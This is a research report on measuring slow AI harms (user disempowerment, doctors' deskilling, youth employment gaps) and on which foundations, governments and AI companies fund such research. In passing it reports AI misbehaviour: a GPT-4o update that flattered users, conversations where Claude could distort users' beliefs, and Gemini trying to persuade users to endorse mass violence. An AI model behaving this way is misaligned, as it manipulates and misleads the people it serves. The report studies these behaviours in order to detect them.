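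Rare harms need far larger trials. Let p₁ be the proportion of people harmed in one arm and p₂ the proportion in the other. The number needed per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

A trial needs about 23,500 people per arm to detect a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 people. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one arm and 47 in the other, so a few wrong diagnoses could change the result. With 30% dropout and the same $500 per person, the trial would cost about $34 million. Searching existing records for such harms costs much less.

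### Records of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. One AI model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, whereas a trial of a thousand people might produce only a few such cases.

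The records also help researchers decide whom to recruit for a trial. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A trial that recruited ordinary users and let them talk about anything would therefore spend much of its budget on conversations about software development.

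The main technical weakness is the grading. More than 95% of the AI model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts a moderate case graded as severe as agreement. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a very low error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in 1.5 million, well over half the number reported. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their rates as precise.

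They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. A user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to the conversation to say so.

The rise in potential for disempowerment was found in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, used because Anthropic, which controls the data, keeps these longer than ordinary ones. The rise was sharpest around June 2025. People had started to talk more about high-risk subjects, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a change caused by the models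 alone should have been more sudden. Users may have become more willing to describe their troubles. Better models could also have produced the trend by making fewer basic mistakes, since complaints about those mistakes would then make up less of the sample.

### Skill loss among doctors

Colonoscopy is a good way to test whether AI erodes skill, because every procedure has a result that researchers can count. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. To measure skill loss, researchers look at how well doctors perform without the software once they are used to it.

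The best-known study, published by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in 2025, covered four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises how the researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

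There are other possible explanations. In comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The study did not report how long they spent looking, which would have helped to test this. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an unassisted procedure. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

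A Norwegian study had a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group's rate after losing the software differed significantly from its rate before having it.

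The two studies conflict less than they appear to. By the usual formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 procedures in each phase. In the last phase, the experienced Norwegian doctors performed 1,045 procedures and the less experienced ones only 476, and two of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 each. For both groups, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so their normal improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

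Studying more procedures would not fully solve this, because individual doctors' rates moved in different directions. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate dropped from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. A stronger study would recruit many more doctors and introduce the software at different hospitals in a random order. While the rollout continued, some hospitals would have the software and others would not, so researchers could separate its effect from seasonal changes or a general rise in workload. Each doctor would also perform some procedures without the software every few months, which would show whether any loss of skill grows, stops or reverses.

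### Why attribution is hard in employment data

Labour market records can cover more people than any hospital study. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

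The 19% figure combines two changes. After November 2022, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, which left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. If hospitals had hired more young people for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap would have widened even though nobody in an exposed occupation was worse off.

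*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a research summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, calls the patterns descriptive and lists reasons for and against blaming AI. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers. But the gap shrinks after they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but depend more on the researchers' choice of method. These problems remain even though millions of records almost eliminate random error.

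Two Canadian studies show how much the results depend on the measure. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada looked at movements into and out of work and found that unemployed people had more trouble getting hired in highly exposed occupations, although workers there were about as likely as others to lose or leave their jobs. Both findings can be true, because total employment responds slowly when firms stop hiring but keep their existing staff.

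None of this shows that AI is the cause. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate AI's effect from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada measured a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it.

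Researchers would have better evidence if they knew which firms adopted AI and when. They could then compare early and late adopters, as in the example of public consultations, and check whether hiring in the two groups had moved together before adoption. But early adopters may differ in other ways, such as having more money or facing more pressure to cut costs. A company introducing AI in stages could avoid this problem by choosing at random which branches get it first.

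### Simulations

Researchers can use simulations to study what they can't practically or ethically try on people. Sharma and colleagues used one to study whether ordinary training discourages an assistant from disempowering its users. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a dubious belief, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They generated 32 replies to each and had a preference model choose among them.

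Choosing from a larger number of replies imitates stronger training. Doing so did not much change the rate of disempowering replies, even though Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This suggests that this kind of training would not fix the problem. The researchers deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the result does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

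Simulated users can also hold hundreds of long conversations overnight, and a researcher can change one feature at a time. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which a user discloses things, the gaps between sessions and the memory settings. They caution that a program imitating a distressed or dependent user can show how the assistant responds, but is not evidence that a person would become distressed or dependent.

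Simple mathematical models can help with another decision, which is when to measure people. Suppose an effect grows by an amount g each week and a fraction f of the existing effect fades, so that

next week's effect = (1 − f) × this week's effect + g.

Suppose a trial finds an effect of 0.2 standard deviations after three weeks. If nothing fades, the effect added each week, g, is about 0.067, and the total would reach almost 3.5 standard deviations after a year, which would be enormous. If half the effect fades each week, g is about 0.114 and the total never rises above 0.23. The three-week result fits both cases equally well, but by week six the predicted effects are 0.40 and 0.225, so three more weeks of testing could help considerably in telling them apart. Real effects may follow neither pattern, but a funder could use such a calculation to decide whether to pay for extending the trial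 to six weeks before committing to a full year.

### Repeated evaluation of the same system

Researchers can also test an AI system at regular intervals, both within long conversations and each time the developer releases a new version. A single round of testing is not enough. For example, a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had looked good in most tests before release. OpenAI said the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

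OpenAI's trial with a small number of users measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use, all of which can improve when an assistant becomes more flattering. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one rather than the neutral or the challenging one. Participants were more likely to say that the affirming chatbot understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

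OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic. It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. These tests should catch an assistant that flatters people from the first reply, but one that begins candidly and becomes more agreeable over a hundred exchanges would need a longer test.

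One test could use 200 scripted conversations, each with 100 messages from a simulated user who slowly becomes more certain that a friend has betrayed them. Evaluators would score the assistant near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of each conversation. They would check whether it grows more certain about something unresolved or repeatedly omits other explanations, two patterns that Li and colleagues describe. They would run every script several times, because the replies vary, and repeat the set with memory switched on. They would then run the same scripts on each new version of the assistant. Evaluators should keep some scripts private, because developers might train a model on public ones.

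The scoring can change over time too, especially if another AI model does it. Evaluators can check for this by rescoring the same set of old conversations in every round. If the scores for those conversations go up, the grader has changed. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by applying one grading system to conversations from the whole year.

Repeated evaluation can give early warning that an assistant's behaviour has changed, and it costs far less than following thousands of people. Evaluation cannot show whether anyone was harmed, so its value depends on trials or observational studies that connect the behaviour to an outcome.

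### When the model changes during the study

Most AI products change well before a long study can finish. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. Researchers following ChatGPT users at the time could have been studying a changed product without knowing it.

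Updating an AI model during a randomised trial can dilute the result. Suppose one arm uses an assistant and the other does not, and the original version would produce a harmful effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers recruit about 390 people per arm, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Halfway through, the developer replaces the model with one that does no harm, and the average effect falls to 0.1. The chance of detecting it drops to about 29%. Even if the trial detects an effect, its estimate will be an average across both versions rather than the effect of either one. Harm from the first version may also continue after the switch, and the researchers could mistakenly blame the second.

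Studies that compare the same people before and after they start using AI are even more vulnerable. They have no comparison group over the same months, so researchers cannot tell whether a change came from the update, longer use, or something else that happened around that time.

The simplest protection is to use the same version of the model throughout the study. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with a dated version of GPT-4o, and Pedersen and colleagues did it with the colonoscopy software in a study that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Researchers need either a guarantee that the supplier will keep the version available or a model they can download and run themselves. This approach gives a clear answer about one version, but most people may have stopped using it by the time the results appear. Participants may also use newer assistants outside the study, so researchers should ask about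 this in every survey.

Researchers could also hold the behaviour constant and let the model change. To test whether flattery harms people, they could move both arms of a trial to a new model on the same day, with one chatbot instructed to affirm users and the other to stay neutral. Before the switch, they would repeat the checks that Ibrahim and colleagues made at the start, and adjust the instructions until the two chatbots differed by as much as before. The result would then be about flattery in general and depend less on any single model.

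Some studies need to follow a product as the public uses it, including its updates. Researchers running these studies should record which version was used in each conversation and enrol people gradually over the year. If everyone starts on the same day, an update released five months later reaches them all after five months of use, and researchers cannot separate its effects from those of long use. With staggered enrolment, the same update reaches some people in their first month and others in their tenth.

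If the supplier agrees to keep two versions running, researchers can also randomize who gets the update first. Half of the users might switch immediately and the other half eight weeks later, which would allow a direct comparison of the versions. It is more expensive to find out whether the new version changes the harm caused by using the assistant. A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects of two versions as it does to detect a single effect of 0.1. About 12,560 people would have to complete the trial, which means recruiting about 17,900 if 30% drop out. At $500 per recruit, the trial would cost nearly $9 million.

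Few studies could afford to do this for every update, so it makes sense to run the scripted conversations on each new version first. If an earlier trial linked harm to frequent affirmation, and the new version affirms users just as often, the trial's result probably still applies. If the behaviour has changed a lot, the researchers can start a new comparison with newly recruited people. Before the study begins, they should set aside money for such a comparison and decide how large a change would trigger one. Otherwise they could choose the threshold after seeing which version made the results look better.

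## What do foundations and governments pay for?

A year-long trial can cost millions of dollars, and repeating it for new versions of a product costs more. Foundations and governments have promised enough money for AI work to cover many such trials, but they have reserved little of it for slow risks. Most grants that suit the subject last 18 months or less.

### Money pledged, approved and paid

Funders announce money at different stages. A pledge is a promise to spend a certain amount over some period. A funder approves a grant once it has picked a recipient and a sum, and may then pay in instalments over several years. Some announcements mix these stages, so a large figure can include money that nobody has received.

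The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced in October 2025 that Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, had pledged $500 million over five years. The first pooled grants followed in May 2026 and totaled more than $18 million, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). But $10 million of that was for an open call that had not started, so the coalition had awarded a little over $8 million, less than 2% of the pledge. The foundations may have spent more separately. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reported that they would first coordinate their own grants and later pool money in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

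The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grantmaking platform, counts about $409 million in public AI-related grants from Coefficient in 2025. Coefficient's AI fund made 189 of these grants, worth $324.3 million. The other $85.0 million came from its fund for global catastrophic risks, so some of it may have gone to work on risks other than AI.

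The true figure could also be higher, because Coefficient does not list every grant. It says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is more than its public list shows for the whole AI fund. For 2026, Coefficient has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds. By mid-October its lists showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the same two funds, but not a $160 million grant it had announced in July.

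The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for wealthy donors and publishes recommendations, which are made before any payment. Its main 2026 round had two donors, Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Twelve part-time recommenders worked in three tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness). According to Manifund, they recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of SFF's $14–28 million estimate.

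Most of the surprise came from the Freedom track, which was forecast to receive $2–4 million and received $31.22 million. The Main track received $13.49 million and the Fairness track $8.02 million. SFF attributes the remaining $10.40 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the recommenders' views.

These sums can still change. SFF reduced the total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after it published the list on 30 September 2026. It also withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, although it had already paid that person a smaller grant.

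Other funders use looser terms. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy "directed" more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Longview works mainly by recommending grants to donors, who then make them. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had "mobilized" over $60 million in 2026 by August. Money counted this way may not have reached researchers yet.

### Totals that overlap

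The same money can also appear in several funders' totals. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists the same grant, because Good Ventures is the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started. BlueDot now makes grants itself, and had given away $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. Adding up the three funders' totals could therefore count some of this money three times.

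Grants made on advice can also be counted more than once. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says its staff advise more than 20 other donors and can refer them to pooled funds, including Longview's. If the adviser, the fund and the donor each report the same grant, it appears in three totals. Some pools also combine public, charitable and company money. For example, the AI Security Institute's £27 million Alignment Project has backing from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

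Manifund expects this double counting to make little difference to the overall picture. The overlap matters more to a researcher who wants several independent sources of support. Moskovitz's money funds most of Coefficient's grants and 46% of SFF's main round. He also funds Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn supports both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Different people choose the grants at each funder, so a researcher rejected by one may still be accepted by another. But a change in one donor's wealth or priorities could affect all three.

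### Foundations and slow risks

The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has made the clearest private commitment to slow risks. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it in September 2026 with €50 million committed over three to seven years. The fund lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour as one of its topics. The others are loss of control over AI, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, concentration of power, and international agreements and how to verify them.

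The commitment amounts to €7 million to €17 million a year. If the fund divided it equally among the six topics, gradual effects would receive €1.2 million to €2.8 million a year. The higher amount could pay for one year-long trial with about 4,500 recruits, but the lower amount could not. The actual split will depend on who applies, because the fund supports promising people rather than set projects. Its parent foundation's past grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and an initiative for AI whistleblowers, neither of which specialises in gradual effects.

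Longview's call for proposals on extreme power concentration, which closed in July 2026, covered one possible slow risk in more detail. Applicants could propose to collect data on labour's falling share of income, or to study what happens when a government's revenue comes from AI and no longer depends on its citizens. Both developments are steps in the gradual disempowerment argument. But Longview told applicants to focus tightly on extreme concentration of power, not on existing inequalities or technology policy in general. Applicants who wanted to study falling pay among translators, for example, would have had to link it convincingly to extreme concentration of power.

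Humanity AI covers more of the subject but pays for different kinds of work. Nine of its first grants were for $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute received one of these for research and policy work on AI's effects on labour, the climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center received another to help journalists report on AI. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project in which Data & Society, a research institute, and the Digital Public Library of America will host discussions in libraries about how communities should use AI. These projects may help the public respond to slow harms, but going by the Mellon Foundation's descriptions, most are advocacy, journalism or public education, and none measures the same people repeatedly over a long period.

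The same is probably true of much of the €10 million announced in the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund supports civil society organisations in 27 countries, and its grantees have campaigned for legal protections against discrimination and biometric surveillance.

Coefficient Giving's AI fund addresses slow risks mostly by implication. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* names "drastic societal change" among the dangers that could threaten civilisation, alongside misuse and loss of control. The fund supports technical safety research, AI governance and training, and has a separate category for projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrived soon. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $3.6 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI trends and impacts, which could include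 slow economic effects. That sum is less than 1% of Coefficient's public AI-related grants in 2025.

The wording of Coefficient's newest call, Project Tailwind, would probably exclude smaller slow harms. The call opened in September 2026 and offers between $200,000 and more than $200 million to people who start new AI safety organisations. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An applicant could propose to measure how institutions lose the ability to act without AI, since Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis connects that kind of weakness to catastrophe. A proposal on loneliness among chatbot users would be less likely to pass the filter.

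SFF's priorities also overlap only partly with slow risks. Most of its grants are for reducing existential risk from AI, and Tallinn's stated interests include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. SFF did hold a smaller round in 2026 on human self-enhancement and empowerment, with $2–4 million available, but it had not published the recommendations by 1 November.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 academic projects on AI safety in 2025. One of its three funding calls in 2026 was for research on safety when many AI agents interact, which can be a slow risk if agents collude or fail together over years of use. Schmidt Sciences and its partners, including Google DeepMind and the British government research agency ARIA, offered up to $10 million for this research. The other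 two calls were on trustworthy AI and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not announced winners for any of the three calls.

### The UK's Systemic Safety Grants

The UK has run the government programme closest to this subject. The government announced £8.5 million for it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). Applications opened that October for a first phase worth £4 million, with about 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The £8.5 million is a planned total that includes £4.5 million for later phases.

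The programme funds work on the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, and excludes work to improve the models themselves. On AI-generated misinformation, for example, a project on how people can recognise trustworthy content would qualify, but a project to make a model's answers more accurate would not. The AI Security Institute invited proposals on subjects including over-reliance, education and the labour market, but was less interested in highly advanced AI that might take more than five years to develop. The programme therefore suits research on dependence or loss of skill much better than research on the later stages of gradual disempowerment.

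The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 300 teams applied for the institute's systemic AI safety grants. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, fewer than 7% of applicants. The rules, in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (the institute changed its name in 2025), allowed the organisers to use partial randomisation to choose which proposals reached the panel. Researchers own what they produce, but they must make every reasonable effort to share it with the public and release any software under an open-source licence.

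One project, led by Caitlin Bentley of King's College London with two marine technology companies, concerns people who supervise automated vessels. *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* (2025), a conference abstract from the Electric & Hybrid Marine World Expo, names deskilling as a main risk because operators who once controlled a vessel now mostly watch it. The researchers planned to examine how simulated training prepares people for unexpected failures. According to Marine Technology News, they and their partners have since delivered a simulation platform on which operators can practise and test underwater systems before using them at sea. The platform could be used to test operators' unaided skill repeatedly, but someone would have to keep testing the same people after the grant ended to find out how quickly they lose that skill.

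A second project, led by Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, is developing ways to investigate systemic AI safety incidents and learn from them. Investigators could use these methods to notice when several small failures have a common cause. They would still need other evidence for harms that never produce an incident, such as people gradually losing confidence in their own judgement.

At the University of Edinburgh, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and two colleagues are studying how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. This strand of the programme is meant to show how collusion might arise without anyone designing it. Games are quick and cheap to repeat, so a 12-month grant suits this work better than it suits the study of operators. Several other projects, including one on confidential computing and another on privacy and wearable devices, have little to do with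 slow harms.

The programme covers risks over the next two to five years, but its projects last only one year. Researchers can define a measure or collect a baseline in a year, and can sometimes test a remedy, but they can't observe an effect that takes three years to appear. The institute always intended the first phase to identify directions for larger grants, so the programme's value for slow risks depends heavily on whether the second phase supports follow-up measurements of the same people and institutions.

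### Other public money

Funders with broader aims pay for some British research on slow effects. UKRI (2025), the national research funding agency, supports early-career fellowships on how AI is changing science. In one, Youyou Wu of University College London is examining how the language of scientific papers changes as more researchers write with AI, and how this might affect AI-assisted peer review. This slow cultural effect is unusually well recorded, because old papers remain available for comparison. RAI UK, a research programme on responsible AI, has funded a project to measure AI's impact on the gender pay gap.

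Science|Business' *From gender-based violence to digital excesses* describes a draft of the European Union's 2026–27 research programme that includes calls for research on how AI-generated content could manipulate public opinion and how private companies' involvement in democracy affects political inequality in the long term. The second call is close to the political part of the gradual disempowerment argument, although it is about companies in general. The draft doesn't show whether the money was later awarded. The European Commission cut three democracy topics from its 2025 plans, then restored them for 2026–27.

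The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models, needs tests of whether those models manipulate people. It relies on outside groups for some of this work, which donors have partly funded. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes two such grants in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). FAR.AI, a research group that was developing evaluations for the Office's consortium on manipulation, received $500,000. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force that had to finish before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

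In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused to endorse such violence itself when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. This is a good result for a small evaluation, but the test did not measure how months of persuasion affect a person's beliefs.

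In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on AI interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its second call, open to American universities until early November 2026, offered about $1.5 million per project for one year. This is generous, but the topics concern the reliability of AI systems, not their gradual effects on people. The UK's Challenge Fund has a similar emphasis. It offers £50,000–£200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

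### Could any of this pay for a five-year study?

The programmes differ in who chooses the projects and how long the money lasts. In the table, "explicit" means the funder names a slow risk as a subject, and "incidental" means some of the work could help study one.

| Programme | How it awards money | Time covered | Slow risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Rolling applications of 1–3 pages | From early research to several years | Explicit |
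| UK Systemic Safety Grants | Open call, outside reviewers, expert panel, final choice by the institute | 12 months | Explicit |
| Longview's call on power concentration | Open call with proposals of 300 words | 6–18 months, with larger renewals possible | Explicit, for one risk |
| Humanity AI | Grants from a pooled fund, with an open call planned | Five years for the whole initiative | Explicit on jobs, democracy and education |
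| Coefficient Giving | Mostly grants that its staff seek out, with some open calls | Two or three years for some large grants | Incidental |
| SFF's main round | Applications, with recommenders who advise the donors | One round at a time | Incidental |
| Schmidt Sciences' multi-agent call | Open call with partner funders | 1–2 years | Incidental |
| Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | Commissioned work, partly paid for by donors | Six months for Apart Research's task force | Incidental |
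| AI Forge | Open call to American universities | One year | Not addressed |

A researcher who relied on one-year grants would need five in a row to finish a five-year study. If each renewal has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of receiving all four renewals is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With 18-month grants, the study needs three renewals, and the chance rises to 51%. With three-year grants, it needs one, and the chance is 80%. The real odds could be much worse if the researcher has to enter a new competition each time, given the UK programme's success rate of under 7%.

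Gaps between grants are also a problem. SFF's main round closed in April 2026, and applicants waited more than five months for the recommendations. A laboratory experiment can usually wait that long, but researchers who miss a planned survey cannot later measure how people felt at the time. SFF also offers faster Speculation Grants, which about 40 people can each approve from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. These could keep a study going between longer grants, if one of the 40 people considered it important. The UK's Challenge Fund usually pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, so a small organisation would need enough money of its own to pay staff and participants first.

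Longview prefers short projects because it thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards concentrated power could happen within five years, and it asked for useful results "in months rather than years". If it is right about the timing, a study that reports only in 2031 may come too late to help. Researchers could partly address this by publishing results after each round of measurement. For example, a first report after six months might describe how officials use AI, and later ones could show whether they can still do the work without it. Longview is open to supporting projects for longer, but researchers would have to start without a guarantee of later funding.

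General support for an organisation probably suits a long study better than a single-project grant, because the organisation can decide for itself to keep collecting data. Coefficient gave BlueDot three years of this kind of support and has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that might resist their developers. Neither organisation mainly studies slow harms, but Coefficient has shown that it will make large commitments for more than a year. Coefficient's staff find most recipients themselves, so a university team without connections in the field may struggle to get their attention.

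Government funding may be no steadier than private donations. Founders Pledge judged in 2026 that political support for the UK's AI safety institutions had weakened, and gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend them. The EU's changes to its democracy research are a smaller example of the same weakness. A study that depended on one public programme could lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its results.

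Even the longest pledges might not last for a whole study. If researchers began recruiting participants in January 2027 and followed them for five years, they would finish at the end of 2031. Humanity AI's five-year pledge ends in late 2030. GTR's money could last until 2033, but if the fund spends it in three years, it could run out as early as September 2029. To be safe, the researchers would need the full sum in advance or a written commitment from another funder to take over.

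## What do AI companies and their foundations pay for?

AI companies have recently promised far more money than the funders above, and it can reach research on slow risks through four channels. Companies employ their own researchers, make grants to outsiders, and give away computing power or access to their models. The fourth channel is shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, held by a foundation and a fund that could pay for research later. The shares are worth much more than the other three channels combined, but so far very little of that money can be traced to studies of slow harms.

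### Research inside the companies

Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda in May for the Anthropic Institute, an in-house group that uses internal company information to study AI's impact on the world. The agenda covers how AI spreads through the economy, threats and society's resilience to them, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI to develop AI. Research on how AI affects jobs and everyday life would fit this agenda.

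Anthropic also runs the Economic Index, which it launched in February 2025 to track how people use AI in their work. It plans to build the Index into longitudinal datasets with regular public releases. These could show, for example, whether accountants hand over more of a task to Claude each year. Researchers would need to combine the datasets with employment records or repeated tests to learn what happens to the accountants' pay or to their skill at working without AI.

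OpenAI has concentrated more on psychological effects. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) mentions HealthBench, the company's test of how well models answer health questions, and its own research on emotional use of ChatGPT. Four OpenAI employees also co-authored the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.

In 2024, Google DeepMind published a long report on the ethics of AI assistants that discusses dependence, manipulation and effects on society. It is mostly analysis and does not follow users over time. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published a survey of 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the tasks they gave it. This may be an early sign of lost skill, but a single survey can't show whether anyone's thinking had changed.

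None of the four companies appears to publish a budget or staff count for this kind of research. Anthropic has promised $200 million for outside research on the economy, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it spends more or less than that on its own economists. Without these figures, nobody can calculate how much the industry spends on slow risks. A company could also cut its in-house work sharply, and the only public sign would be a drop in the number of papers it publishes.

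### Grants to outside researchers

OpenAI's grants on social effects have been small. In December 2025, it offered up to $2 million in total for research on AI and mental health. More than 1,000 applicants responded, though they had less than three weeks to do so. A panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts chose the winners. In January 2026, the company announced that it had notified them, but it did not name them. If the average grant was $50,000, OpenAI could have funded 40 projects, or fewer than 4% of the applicants.

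The company asked for outputs that could inform its safety work, such as datasets, evaluations, and research on mental health slang that automated filters might miss. This is useful foundational work, because a filter that doesn't recognise how teenagers describe self-harm will miss warning signs no matter how long researchers run it. But researchers can't tell from a dataset of such phrases whether months of chatbot use leaves teenagers better or worse off.

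OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a second round of grants to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 applicants. OpenAI is providing $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in credits for the use of its models. The projects last six months and will report in 2027.

Three of them could help researchers track slow risks:

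- The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two American think tanks, will run a commission that links observable signs of disruption in the job market to policies that governments could adopt in response.
- The Tax Foundation will analyse how AI could shift government revenue between wages, profits and capital gains. The gradual disempowerment argument depends partly on such a shift.
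- Yonsei University will test whether AI can help people assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government, and will produce a pilot dataset and a codebook.

The codebook may be the most useful of these for long-term research, because another team could apply it to the assembly's records in five or ten years. Six months is enough time to create that baseline but not to observe a trend. The remaining projects range from electricity supply to biological risks, and several have little connection to slow harms.

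OpenAI says the grants are meant to help others test, challenge and build on the ideas in a policy paper it published in April 2026. The company therefore still set the starting point, but this doesn't show whether such sponsorship changes what researchers find.

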